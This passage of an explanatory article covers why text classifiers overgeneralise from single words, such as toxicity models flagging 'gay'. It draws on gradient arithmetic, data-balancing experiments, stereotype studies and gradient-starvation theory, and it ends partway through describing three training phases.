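# Overgeneralisation in text classifiers: why models that can use context still judge by single words

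## How a classifier learns from its errors, and what it learns about a word

A text classifier is a model that assigns a label, such as toxic or non-toxic, to a piece of text. An early one built at Jigsaw, a unit of Google, gave the sentence "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score, though nothing in it is hostile. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) reported in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* that the model had learned to associate the word "gay" itself with toxicity.

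A word-label association is this learned tendency to predict a label because a certain word is present. A classifier overgeneralises when it applies one in contexts where it does not hold. The error also occurs outside toxicity detection and with words that don't name social groups. *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (Wang and Culotta, 2020) fitted a simple classifier to sentences from film reviews and found that it treated "spielberg" as praise. It also gave more weight to "Seagal", the name of an actor known for martial-arts films, than to "failure". The Jigsaw case is puzzling because its model was a neural network of a type that can take the surrounding words into account. The arithmetic of training is short and helps explain how the model could have that ability and still react to one word.

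### From labelled texts to weights

Training starts with a dataset of texts, each with its correct label, usually supplied by human raters. For toxicity, the label is 1 if the comment is toxic and 0 if it is not. The simplest classifier in common use is logistic regression, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Logistic Regression and Text Classification*, present as the unit from which neural networks are built. It represents a text as a list of numbers called features, such as "1 if the text contains this word, 0 if it doesn't". It multiplies each feature by a weight, then adds the results and a constant called the bias to get a score z. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z), converts z into a probability between 0 and 1. A score of zero becomes a probability of 0.5, which is the usual decision boundary.

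Training also needs a measure of how wrong a prediction is. The standard one is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, a model gives a film review a 0.70 chance of being positive. If the review is positive the loss is 0.36, and if it is negative the loss is 1.2. Gradient descent lowers the average loss by changing all the weights a little at a time, always in the direction in which the loss falls fastest. Working out that direction for logistic regression takes some calculus, but the answer is one line:

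push on a weight = (label − predicted probability) × feature

The difference in brackets is the error signal. It is close to zero for a text that the model already labels correctly and confidently. If a text lacks a feature, the last factor is zero, so that feature's weight doesn't change, however wrong the model was. The update changes the weight of every feature that is present, whether or not the feature had anything to do with the label.

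Jurafsky and Martin give a one-step example that shows this last property. All weights start at zero, the learning rate (the fraction of each push that the model applies) is 0.1, and the first training example is a positive review containing three positive words and two negative ones. The model predicts 0.5, so the error is +0.5. The weight on positive words correctly rises to 0.15, but the weight on negative words also rises, to 0.10, because the review contains them too. Only later negative reviews that contain negative words can bring it back down.

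The error signal also shrinks as training goes on. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, write the loss in terms of the margin, which is how far the score for an example lies on the correct side of the decision boundary. The size of the error is then 1/(1 + e^margin), which is 0.5 at a margin of zero, 0.12 at a margin of 2 and less than 0.02 at a margin of 4. The weights therefore learn quickly early in training, while errors are large, and later corrections change them much less.

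### A toy case

Suppose a classifier has two features, "contains the word" and "is hostile", and that a comment is toxic exactly when it is hostile. The training set has 100 comments: 10 hostile ones with the word, 10 hostile ones without it, 80 friendly ones without it, and no friendly ones with it. When the weights are zero, every prediction is 0.5, so the error is +0.5 for every toxic comment and −0.5 for every friendly one.

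| Comments | Number | Error on each | Push on "contains the word" | Push on "is hostile" | Push on the bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile, with the word | 10 | +0.5 | +5 | +5 | +5 |
| Hostile, without the word | 10 | +0.5 | 0 | +5 | +5 |
| Friendly, without the word | 80 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | −40 |
| Friendly, with the word | 0 | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | | +5 | +10 | −30 |

The word's weight gets a push of +5, although hostility alone determines the label. No later step undoes this, because only comments that contain the word can move its weight. All ten of those comments are toxic, and a predicted probability is always below 1, so their error is always positive. The 80 friendly comments don't contain the word, so they have no effect on its weight.

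With a learning rate of 0.01, the first step leaves the weights at 0.05 for the word and 0.10 for hostility, with a bias of −0.30. A friendly comment with the word now gets a probability of 0.438, slightly above the 0.426 for a friendly comment without it. This model would not flag the comment, because the many friendly examples keep lowering the bias. But the toy case is easier than a real one, because hostility is a ready-made feature, while a real classifier has to infer it from many different words, most of them rare. Without the hostility feature, fitting the model pushes the probability for any text with the word towards 1, friendly or not. Real classifiers fall somewhere in between, and whether a raised score becomes a false positive (a harmless text that the classifier flags) depends on the threshold. Slides from Jigsaw on the website of Data Council give 0.82 for "The Gay and Lesbian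 Film Festival starts today", which most thresholds would catch, and 0.46 for a sentence defining what a Muslim is.

Regularisation, a standard penalty on large weights, helps only a little. Jurafsky and Martin describe it as the cure for the very high weight that a feature gets when it occurs in only one class. In the toy case, the penalty pulls the word's weight back towards zero, but the examples always push it up, so the two balance at a positive weight. The same penalty also shrinks the useful weight on hostility.

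If we now add 10 friendly comments that contain the word, each has an error of −0.5. Together they push the word's weight by −5, so the total for the first step is zero. These comments are counterexamples, which are training examples where the word appears with the opposite of its usual label. A shortcut, which much of the literature calls a spurious feature, is a cue like this word that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. Puli and colleagues define counterexamples as the examples that a classifier using only the shortcut gets wrong.

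The push on the word's weight is zero only at the first step. Because most comments are friendly, that step lowers the bias and with it every prediction. Half of the comments with the word are toxic, so on average the model now underestimates how likely they are to be toxic, and the second push on the word's weight is about +1.5. With more training, the word's weight levels off at roughly 0.8 while the weight on hostility keeps growing, so the word slowly comes to matter less in comparison. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, studied a very similar four-group problem in which the two labels are equally common and the shortcut agrees with the label in a fraction p of the examples. The first updates push the shortcut's weight in proportion to 2p − 1, which is zero only when the shortcut agrees with the label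 exactly half the time. Later updates reduce the shortcut's share of the decision, but the share shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is training time, so going from a thousand steps to a million halves it.

### Right on average

There is a general rule behind these pushes. If training without a penalty runs until the loss can fall no further, the total push on every weight must be zero. For the weight on a word, that means the errors over all texts containing the word cancel out, or in other words:

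mean predicted probability over texts with the word = share of those texts labelled positive

In the first version of the toy case, the share is 1, which no finite weight can reach, so the word's weight keeps rising slowly for as long as training continues. With the ten counterexamples, the share is one half.

The rule also applies outside language. In *Equity-Directed Bootstrapping* (2021), the features mark a patient's racial or ethnic group, the label is death by suicide, and the fitted probabilities for each group add up to the number of its patients who died by suicide. *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) uses the term multiaccuracy for predictions that are right on average over each of a set of groups. It also covers training with a common penalty on the absolute size of the weights, where the average error for each feature may not be zero but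 stays within a bound.

This rule constrains only the average, so a model can satisfy it without learning anything about context. In the toy case, twenty comments contain the word, ten hostile and ten friendly. A model that gives the hostile ones 1 and the friendly ones 0 satisfies the rule, but so does a model that gives all twenty 0.5. The other feature, hostility, separates the two models because its weight must satisfy its own rule. If no feature marks the difference in context, training can get only the average right. *Low-Degree Multicalibration* (2022) constructs a case with two yes-or-no features in which logistic regression is right on average for each feature but tends to rank the cases within one of the groups in the wrong order.

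### When context adds and when it reverses

In the toy case, the word and the hostility are separate cues whose weights are added together. Even the simplest model can get the correct answer by putting a large weight on hostility and none on the word. So if a classifier gets this kind of problem wrong, it cannot be because the model is too simple to express the contextual distinction, which is the difference in label between texts that share a word.

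An additive model cannot capture other distinctions. Consider four snippets from reviews, "good", "bad", "not good" and "not bad", and two features, "has 'bad' in place of 'good'" and "has 'not'". The model needs a positive score for "good" and "not bad", and a negative score for "bad" and "not good". But the scores of "good" and "not bad" add up to twice the bias plus both weights, and so do the scores of "bad" and "not good". No choice of weights can work, because the first sum would have to be positive and the second negative. When logistic regression is trained on equal numbers of the four snippets, the pushes cancel and the weights never change from their starting values. Every prediction stays at 0.5, and the rule about averages holds exactly for both features.

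The remedy is a feature interaction, a feature that depends on a combination of others, such as "contains 'not' directly before 'bad'". Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a handwritten rule that counts "love" as positive unless "don't" comes before it, and they describe templates that create a feature for every pair of neighbouring words. But any one pair occurs far less often than either of its words, so the classifier has far fewer examples from which to learn the pair's weight. In toxicity detection, a single hostile word can be enough to decide the label, as with "hate" in "I hate all gay people", but telling "gay" as a schoolyard insult from "gay" as a self-description requires the word and its surroundings together.

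Neural networks can use context in the sense that they build such combinations themselves. Training still adjusts each weight in proportion to the error signal, now multiplied by how strongly that weight affects the score. If the errors are already close to zero without a certain combination, training does little to build it.

Most developers now start from a pretrained model rather than from random weights. Pretraining means training on a large body of general text, mostly by predicting words. Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the labelled task. Fine-tuning uses the same error signal as training from random weights, but a pretrained network may already compute something close to "is hostile" or "is a negation" from the whole sentence. Training on the labelled examples then only has to put weight on that feature.

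### Why an ordinary test misses the error

Developers normally check a classifier on a test set held out from the same collection as the training set. In the version of the toy case without counterexamples, the test set also has no friendly comments with the word, so a classifier that flags every hostile comment and every comment with the word scores 100%, the same as the correct classifier. If one in a hundred test comments is friendly and contains the word, a classifier that gets all of those wrong and everything else right still scores 99%.

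In Jigsaw's test on 31,866 held-out comments, the original classifier had an AUC of 0.960, meaning that a randomly chosen toxic comment had a 96% chance of getting a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A version that Dixon and colleagues had modified to reduce the bias scored 0.959, so this test alone would not have revealed the bias.

Checking a model's probabilities as well as its decisions can still miss the error. *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026) points out that a model's average prediction can match the true rate of positives while its probabilities are off within subgroups. A model that gives 0.5 to all twenty comments with the word would pass even a check confined to texts with that word. Wang and Culotta instead divide the test data by whether the shortcut helps or misleads, and measure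 accuracy separately for each group. For example, they put negative sentences with "spielberg" in one group and positive ones in the other. This works only if somebody has already guessed which words to check. Otherwise the error shows up when the mix of texts changes, such as when Spielberg makes a bad film or people start using the word in the twenty comments to describe themselves.

### Four explanations

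Researchers have offered four explanations for why a model that can use context fails to. Dixon and colleagues blamed the data, writing that with too few counterexamples the model has "no error signal that would require these distinctions". A second explanation is that gradient descent picks up an easy cue early and can then be slow to learn a harder one, even when the data contains counterexamples. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves this for a small network on a task where the correct label depends on an interaction like the one in "not bad". A third is that the network does represent the context internally, but the final weights, which turn its representation into a label, give that information too little influence. The fourth is that the behaviour is not always a mistake, because where texts with a certain word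 really are toxic more often, a classifier that cannot be sure of the context has good reason to raise its estimate.

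## First view: the training data lack counterexamples

Dixon and colleagues analysed 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's Talk pages, where editors discuss changes to articles. Human raters had marked each comment as toxic or non-toxic. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. Their classifier was a convolutional network, which passes filters over short runs of neighbouring words and can therefore respond to a phrase as a unit. They argued that if harmless comments containing the word are too rare, a model that treats "gay" as toxic makes hardly any errors for training to correct.

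Conversation AI's *Unintended Bias in Machine Learning*, from the research project behind Jigsaw's toxicity models, adds that lopsided data can mislead a model in this way even if the raters' judgements perfectly represent the wider population. Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* gives the same explanation. Jigsaw's team audited the raters' labels and found them accurate, and a second audit found that most comments with terms for race, religion and gender were toxic. On this account, the labels are correct but the data contain too few non-toxic comments that use these terms.

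### Adding the missing comments

If a shortage of counterexamples causes the error, adding some should reduce it. Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles to the training data, choosing passages that contained the identity terms most overrepresented in toxic comments. They assumed that Wikipedia passages were harmless, and a check of 1,000 confirmed this for 99.5% of them. For each term, they added enough passages to bring the toxic share of the texts containing it down to that of the whole dataset. They did this separately for each range of comment length, because toxic comments tend to be short and the network was sensitive to length.

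Dixon and colleagues also trained a control on the original comments plus 4,620 random article passages. These were roughly as long as the chosen ones, according to Conversation AI's *Unintended Bias Analysis*, the documentation for the project's code. The control and the balanced model were therefore trained on about the same amount of extra text, but with different words. The researchers trained each version ten times, since two runs on the same data can give different models.

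To measure the bias, they inserted 50 identity terms into templates such as "I am a [term] person, ask me anything" and "I hate all [term]". This gave 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. Because every term goes into the same templates, a classifier that ignored the terms would make errors equally often for each. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless sentences that the classifier flags, and the measure of bias adds up how far each term's rate lies from the overall one:

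false positive equality difference = sum over all terms of |overall FPR − FPR for the term|

A value of zero means every term has the same false positive rate. The false negative version compares how often the classifier misses toxic sentences for each term.

| Measure | Original data | Balancing passages added | Random passages added |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive equality difference | 74.13 | 52.94 | 77.72 |
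| False negative equality difference | 36.73 | 30.73 | 36.91 |
| AUC on the template sentences | 0.952 | 0.960 | 0.946 |
| AUC on ordinary comments | 0.960 | 0.959 | 0.957 |

Random passages made the disparity slightly worse, while the balancing passages cut it by 29% with almost no loss of performance on ordinary comments. This is good evidence that the shortage of harmless comments contributes to the error, but most of the disparity remained.

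These scores are probably sums over the ten training runs. Two rates can differ by at most 1, so a single model tested on 50 terms can't score above 50, but the original model scored 74.13. A notebook by Dixon, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Conversation AI's Pinned AUC Unintended Model Bias Demo*, also computes one figure for each "family" of runs. If the scores are sums, a typical term's false positive rate was about 15 percentage points away from the overall rate before balancing and about 11 points after it.

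### How scarce were the harmless comments?

Dixon and colleagues published percentages rather than counts, but the counts can be estimated. Their test set was 9.6% toxic. If the training set had the same rate, about 12,270 of its 127,820 comments were toxic. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments, or about 370, and in 0.5% of all comments, or about 640. That leaves about 270 non-toxic comments containing the word.

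The number of passages needed to balance a term follows from the same shares. Adding harmless passages until the term's toxic share equals the overall one takes

passages needed = 127,820 × (share of toxic comments with the term − share of all comments with the term)

| Term | Comments | Toxic | Harmless | Toxic share | Passages needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 640 | 370 | 270 | 58% | 3,200 |
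| queer | 77 | 37 | 40 | 48% | 310 |
| homosexual | 260 | 100 | 160 | 38% | 770 |
| lesbian | 51 | 12 | 39 | 24% | 77 |
| muslim | 130 | 25 | 100 | 19% | 130 |
| white | 890 | 110 | 780 | 12% | 260 |
| bisexual | 38 | 1 | 37 | 3% | none |

These estimates are all calculated from rounded figures. The "3%" for "gay" could be anything between 2.5% and 3.5%, which would put the number of harmless comments between about 210 and 330, and the estimates for the rarest terms are rougher still. However, the estimates roughly agree with the number of passages that Dixon and colleagues added. Over all the terms with published shares, about 4,900 passages would be needed, and they added 4,620. Around two thirds of the additions must have gone to "gay".

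The training data therefore contained some counterexamples for "gay", but not many. Google stated that most comments with identity terms were toxic. This fits "gay", and perhaps "queer", but none of the other terms in the table, though Google may have been describing a different version of the training data.

The 270 harmless comments had so little effect partly because their errors were small early in training. A network soon learns the overall rate of toxicity, so suppose it starts by giving every comment a probability of 0.096. Each toxic comment with "gay" then has an error of +0.904, and each harmless one has an error of −0.096. The 370 toxic comments together push the word's weight up by about 334, while the 270 harmless ones push it down by about 26. The harmless comments have little effect until the model begins to overestimate their toxicity. If the word were the only feature, its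 weight would keep rising until the average prediction for comments with "gay" reached 0.58, the share of them that are toxic.

But by then each harmless comment has a large error of −0.58. These errors adjust the weights on every feature that the harmless comments have and the toxic ones lack, so training favours a contextual distinction. "No error signal" is therefore too strong for "gay" as a whole. It is closer to the truth for "lesbian", which has about 40 harmless comments, and it may also be true of particular kinds of comment containing "gay".

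Short harmless comments are the most likely gap in the training data. "I am a gay man" is five words long, and so are many of the test sentences. If most of the 270 harmless comments were long discussions of article content, the network could correct its errors on them by using their length and vocabulary, without learning anything that would help it classify a short self-description. Dixon and colleagues plotted toxicity against length for several terms and found balancing by length "especially important", but they did not report the number of short harmless comments.

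*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) provides better evidence on this point. It compares the first and sixth versions of the toxicity model in Perspective, a public service run by Jigsaw. Developers had built the sixth version with the balancing method, and most of the passages they added were short because the imbalance in the training data had been worst among short comments.

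Borkan and colleagues tested both versions on real comments that raters had labelled for toxicity and for the groups they mention. Among comments of under 100 characters that mention gay or lesbian people, the first version's scores for toxic and harmless comments overlapped almost entirely, and the sixth version scored the harmless ones lower. The change was much smaller across comments of all lengths. Scores did not improve for comments about Black and Asian people, groups for which the developers had added no passages. Scores improved where the developers had added data, as the data explanation predicts, although the two versions may also have differed in other ways.

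### Why most of the disparity survived

Some of the remaining difference comes from the measure itself. The equality difference counts all 50 terms, including those with unusually few false positives, whereas the additions were for the terms with the most lopsided counts. It also sums absolute values over ten runs, so random differences between terms add up instead of cancelling. Even removing every error caused by the word "gay" would have left a good part of the total.

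The added text was also encyclopedia prose, which doesn't read like comments, so a network can label a passage that mentions gay people harmless from its style alone. The error on that passage is then close to zero, and training on it no longer lowers the weight on "gay". The network could therefore have learned that the word is harmless in encyclopedia prose while still treating it as a warning sign in comments. Dixon and colleagues acknowledged the difference in domain but argued that harmless comments of the right kind are expensive to collect because they are rare, and that this rarity caused the bias. They didn't test how much the difference in domain reduced the benefit of the added text.

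"Bisexual" is a harder case for the data explanation. Only about 3% of the Talk page comments with this word were toxic, a third of the average rate, so label counts alone would lead us to expect unusually low toxicity scores. Yet when Borkan and colleagues ran Perspective on template sentences, a harmless sentence with "bisexual" scored as more toxic than a harmless sentence with another term 85% of the time in the first version and 91% in the sixth. One possible reason is that the networks in Conversation AI's published code start from GloVe word vectors, lists of numbers that represent each word based on the words that appear near it in a large body of general text. The vectors for "bisexual" and "gay" are likely to be similar, so what a network learns about one word partly carries over to the other. If so, counterexamples for a word are not enough when words with similar vectors lack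 them.

In the same tests, the first model could already distinguish toxic from harmless sentences when both contained "gay". Among template sentences with the word, it scored a toxic one, such as "I hate all gay people", above a harmless one, such as "I am gay", 98% of the time. But it scored a harmless sentence with "gay" below a toxic sentence with some other term only 57% of the time, barely better than chance. The word had raised the score of every sentence that contained it, as a positive weight does in the toy case. By the sixth version, the 57% had risen to 84%.

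So balancing can work by removing a shift in score that applies to every text containing the word, even if the model gets no better at using context. The template sentences are very easy to classify, though, because the hostile ones use explicit words like "hate" and "gross". The first model also had trouble with context on short real comments, where its scores for toxic and harmless texts overlapped.

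### Why more of the same data does not help

Collecting more comments may not fix a shortage of harmless ones, and *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) explains why. It defines a competency problem as a task in which no single feature, taken alone, gives any information about the label. "Amazing" may be common in positive reviews, but on this view a competent reader would not judge a review by that word, since it also appears in sarcasm and after negation. If the two labels are equally common, exactly half of the texts containing any given word should therefore be positive. This standard is demanding, and one can object that some words are legitimate evidence, but the reasoning about how data drift away from it is still useful.

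Gardner and colleagues model biased data collection as rejection sampling. Somebody draws a text from an ideal source in which the word is uninformative. If the text contains the word and has the negative label, the collector throws it away with probability r and draws again. All other texts stay. Of the texts with the word, the dataset then keeps all of the positive half and a fraction 1 − r of the negative half, so

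P(positive | word) = ½ / (½ + ½(1 − r)) = 1/(2 − r)

With no rejection this is 0.5. Discarding half of the negative texts raises it to 0.67, discarding 90% raises it to 0.91, and discarding all of them raises it to 1, which is the toy case without counterexamples. The formula also applies when nobody discards texts deliberately. Any process that under-collects one combination of word and label has the same effect, such as collecting texts from a website where people mostly mention a group to insult it.

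The size of the dataset does not appear in the formula. What size does affect is the random variation around it. Among n texts that contain the word, the positive share is an average of n independent yes-or-no outcomes, each with probability p = 1/(2 − r), and the variance of such an average is p(1 − p)/n. Since 1 − p = (1 − r)/(2 − r), this gives

variance of the observed share = (1 − r) / ((2 − r)² n)

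(The formula printed in *Competency Problems* squares the whole fraction (1 − r)/(2 − r)², which looks like a slip. With r = 0 it would give 1/(16n), whereas a fair coin gives 1/(4n), the value Gardner and colleagues use in their significance test.) As n grows, the variance shrinks towards zero and the observed share converges on the biased value.

The model also applies to toxicity, where the labels are not equally common. If a fraction q of the source is toxic and the collector rejects harmless texts containing the word with probability r, the toxic share among texts with the word becomes q/(q + (1 − q)(1 − r)). For "gay" on the Talk pages, q = 0.096 and the toxic share is 0.58, so r is about 0.92. The data look as if someone had taken a collection in which "gay" carried no information about toxicity and deleted 92% of the harmless comments containing it. The roughly 3,200 balancing passages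 replace those deleted comments.

Collecting twice as many Talk page comments would give about 740 toxic and 540 harmless comments containing "gay", and the toxic share would still be 58%. A model that relied on the word alone would be as biased as before. But a network that can use context might learn to tell the two kinds of comment apart better from 540 harmless examples than from 270. The argument from rejection sampling shows that more data wouldn't make the word a weaker predictor of toxicity, but it doesn't rule out that more data would make it easier to learn to use context.

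Using a different source of texts does change the share of counterexamples. Gardner and colleagues point out that when annotators write the texts themselves, using more of them can help because their individual habits partly cancel out. Biases they all share, such as those from a stereotype or the wording of the task instructions, remain.

### Finding words with a suspicious share

The same reasoning gives a test for suspicious words. If the expected share of a label is p₀ and a word that occurs n times has an observed share of p̂, then

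z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

measures how far the share lies from what chance would produce. Gardner and colleagues applied this to SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it or does neither (neutral). The three labels are equally common, so p₀ is 1/3. They tested 28,000 words at a significance level of 0.01, divided by the number of words to allow for so many tests, which requires a z of about 4.96.

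If a word occurs 100 times and 40% of those occurrences are in pairs labelled "entailment", z is 1.4 and the excess could easily be chance. If it occurs 10,000 times with the same share, z is 14, and even a share of 36% would be enough for the word to fail the test. This is why the words with the highest scores included some as ordinary as "for" and "to", which lean towards the neutral label. It is also why Gardner and colleagues found far fewer suspicious words in a random quarter of the dataset. The smaller sample was no less biased, but small biases were harder to detect in it.

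Gardner and colleagues also tested whether models learn these small biases, since a bias can be detectable in a dataset without affecting the models trained on it. They gave single-word inputs to a pretrained language model fine-tuned on SNLI, and for each label compared the 50 words with the highest z and the 50 with the lowest. The model gave the label a higher probability for the high-z words, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. In a model fine-tuned on RTE, a similar dataset about a hundredth of the size, the difference was only 2.2 points. As Gardner and colleagues note, one-word inputs are unnatural. A model may rely on a word in isolation that it would ignore in a full sentence. The results show that the models had learned the associations, but not how often those associations override the context.

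### Are the labels themselves biased?

In the cases so far, the labels were correct but the collection of texts was lopsided. A rival explanation is that annotators' stereotypes affect the labels and classifiers then learn these stereotypes. Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes*, using three studies with posts from Gab, a social network with a lot of hateful content.

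In one study, 857 American adults rated eight social groups for warmth and competence, then judged 56 posts that mentioned them. Participants labelled about 3% more posts about a group as hate speech for each point higher they rated its competence on an eight-point scale. Another study examined 27,665 posts labelled by 18 trained annotators. The researchers had no ratings from these annotators, so they estimated stereotypes by using word vectors to measure how close each group's name lies to words for warmth and competence. The annotators disagreed more about posts on groups with low scores and were more likely to apply the hate label when the group scored low on competence.

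For the third study they fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, on a random 80% of these posts, tested it on the rest, and repeated this 100 times. The false positive ratio ranged from 0.03 for posts that mention "Buddhist" to 1.00 for posts that mention "bisexual". Groups with higher warmth and competence scores had fewer false positives and fewer false negatives, so the classifier made more errors of both kinds on posts about groups that people tend to look down on.

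This pattern fits the stereotype account, but it also fits a shortage of counterexamples. Groups that people regard as cold and incompetent are probably attacked more often on Gab, so harmless posts about them would make up a smaller share of the data. The analysis doesn't control for the share of each group's posts that carried the hate label in training, so it can't separate the two explanations. The untrained participants applied the hate label more readily to posts about groups they saw as competent, so a classifier trained on their labels should overflag those groups instead. Some of the extreme ratios may also rest on very few posts. "Non-binary", the rarest term, accounts for 13 predictions in 100 rounds. Each post should land in the test set about 20 times, so those predictions probably all come from a single post.

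The use of word vectors suggests one way to reconcile the two accounts. If a word's vector already carries unfavourable associations from general text, a classifier built on it starts with a bias that comes from neither the labels nor the counts for that word. That would help explain why "bisexual" gets high scores both on Gab and in the Perspective tests.

### When is it fair to blame the model?

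The data explanation implies that some failures come from the training data rather than the model. If the data contain no harmless comments with the word "gay", nothing in them rules out treating the word itself as toxic. Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019) formalised this idea in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*. They treat a sentence as a tree in which each step combines the meanings of smaller parts, as "not" combines with "bad". A training set is fair if it includes every input that each step can receive.

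Their small example uses logic. Each sentence has the form "if A then B", where A is true or false, and B is a truth value preceded by either a negation or an operator that does nothing. There are eight such sentences, and four of them are enough for a fair training set, provided that they cover every combination of inputs each operation can take. "If–then" must appear with all four combinations of truth values, and each of the two operators must appear with both "true" and "false". A learner that works step by step can then get the other four sentences right without having seen them.

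By this standard, a dataset with no harmless uses of "gay" is unfair. The Talk page data included harmless uses of the word, but possibly very few short ones in the first person, so whether the data were fair depends on what counts as a kind of combination. The standard also assumes that the learner sees the correct answer at every intermediate step, while a toxicity dataset has only one label per comment.

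Geiger and colleagues then tested whether networks succeed when the data are fair. They generated pairs of artificial sentences with words such as "every", "some", "no" and "not", and trained six kinds of network to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The networks trained on a fair set of 500,000 pairs and also received the answers for the intermediate phrases. Four standard designs scored between 47% and 54% on new pairs, where guessing would give 33%. One of these had reached 98% on its training data. Two networks whose structure matched the way the sentences combine scored 80% and 90%. Doubling the size of the word vectors barely changed the results.

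None of these networks was pretrained, because the vocabulary was artificial, so the scores are weak evidence of what a pretrained model would do. But they show that a standard network can learn the wrong rule even when its training data contain enough information to determine the right one.

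## Second view: training favours the easy cue even when counterexamples exist

Some researchers attribute the problem to gradient descent, because a shortage of counterexamples can't explain why most of Geiger and colleagues' networks failed on fair training data. They argue that once a network has fitted an easy cue, it either learns the harder distinction very slowly or fits the remaining examples in a way that doesn't generalise to new texts. Most of the evidence comes from small networks and artificial data, where researchers can choose in advance which feature determines the label in every example. Researchers call this the core feature, and in the toy case it was "is hostile".

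### Gradient starvation

As the margin on a training example grows, its error shrinks, and so do the weight updates it produces. Suppose the word "gay" alone has brought the toxic comments that contain it to a margin of 4. The updates for a hostile phrase in the same comments are now about 28 times smaller than at the start, even if the phrase is a better sign of toxicity than the word. Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues named this effect gradient starvation in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018).

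They proved a version of it for a small network and a class with two identifying features. Every example of the class has the common feature, only some have the rare one, and neither occurs outside the class, so both are perfectly reliable. When training stops, the network's score for the rare feature is at most its score for the common one multiplied by the share of examples that have the rare one. At 99.99% confidence, the common feature scores 9.2. A feature found in 10% of the examples then scores at most 0.92, so the network gives a text with only that feature at most a 72% chance of belonging to the class. For a feature found in 1% of the examples, the limit is 52%.

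The theorem doesn't exactly cover the Talk page comments, because "gay" also occurs in harmless ones. But a network might still learn the word before its context, since "gay" occurs in roughly 370 toxic comments, while any particular insulting phrase may occur in only a handful of them.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues also brightened every dog picture and darkened every cat picture, then trained a standard deep network to tell the animals apart. It classified 100% of altered test pictures correctly but only 43.2% of unaltered ones, which is worse than guessing. The animals' shapes were still just as informative, but the network relied on brightness. However, every training picture fitted the brightness rule, so the data explanation accounts for this result equally well.

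*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki and colleagues, 2020) uses a two-dimensional example to show that a small change in the training data can stop a network from using a feature. Each training example is a point on a plane, and each class forms a crescent. When no straight line could separate the classes, a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. The researchers then moved the points slightly, so that a straight line could separate the classes with a narrow gap. The network now used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary ran very close to the points. Longer training, a penalty on large weights, a different optimiser and a different architecture all failed to restore the curved boundary.

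This example also supports the data explanation. The first version contains counterexamples, which are points that the horizontal coordinate alone misclassifies. With these points in the data, the network learned both features. It dropped the vertical coordinate only when none of them remained.

Pezeshki and colleagues also defined starvation formally. A feature is stronger the more it stands out in the training data, and one feature starves another if strengthening the first lowers the trained network's response to the second. They proved that this happens with two features of unequal strength whose learning is linked, in a network so wide that it behaves like a linear model. The theorem covers only the end of training, and as *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) points out, the proof doesn't show the gradients shrinking step by step.

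Psychologists met the same effect in animals decades earlier. Once an animal has learned that a tone predicts a shock, adding a light to the tone teaches it little about the light, a result known as blocking. Rescorla and Wagner explained blocking with a learning rule whose crucial feature, according to *From British Associationism to the Hippocampal Cognitive Map*, is a single prediction error that all the cues share:

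change in a cue's strength = learning rate × (outcome − total strength of all cues present)

If the tone already predicts the shock, the bracketed term is close to zero and the light gains almost no association with the shock. This is the same rule as the classifier's weight update, but without the sigmoid. *An exploration of error-driven learning in simple two-layer networks* describes a simplified form of the rule as equivalent to linear regression and closely related to logistic regression. The animal evidence is not entirely secure, since *Application of a Prediction Error Theory to Pavlovian Conditioning in an Insect* reports that some researchers had trouble replicating blocking in rats.

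### What starvation leaves unexplained

Gradient starvation explains why the network stops learning from examples that fit the shortcut. The errors on counterexamples grow as the shortcut gets stronger, so starvation doesn't explain why the network fails to learn from them.

Suppose a shortcut agrees with the label in 900 of 1,000 examples and gives each of them a margin of 4. Their errors are 0.018 each and add up to about 16. The 100 counterexamples have a margin of −4, so their errors are 0.982 each and add up to about 98. The shortcut's weight therefore falls until the margin is 2.2, where both totals are 90. The shortcut then gives a probability of 0.9 to the label that is right 90% of the time, which is another case of the rule about averages.

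At this balance, each counterexample still has an error of 0.9, so a lack of error signal doesn't explain why the network fails to learn context. The contextual distinction may be slow to learn even with a strong signal, or the network may fit the counterexamples in some other way.

### When the label depends on a combination

LaBonte and Muthukumar analysed the first possibility. In their task, as in the four review snippets with "good", "bad" and "not", only the combination of two inputs determines the label, a pattern called XOR ("exclusive or"). A third input, such as the presence of "spielberg", is the shortcut. It agrees with the label except in the counterexamples, which make up a share λ of the examples. The rest of the d inputs are random.

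The network has two layers. Each neuron multiplies the inputs by its incoming weights, adds up the results, and passes on the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. An outgoing weight then determines how much the neuron adds to or subtracts from the score. Both layers learn at the same time. Every training step uses a fresh batch of examples, so no example repeats and this mechanism doesn't depend on memorisation.

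Training goes through three phases:

- In a very short opening phase, each neuron's outgoing weight and its weight on the shortcut come to have the same sign. They start out random, so in about half of the neurons the signs initially differ.
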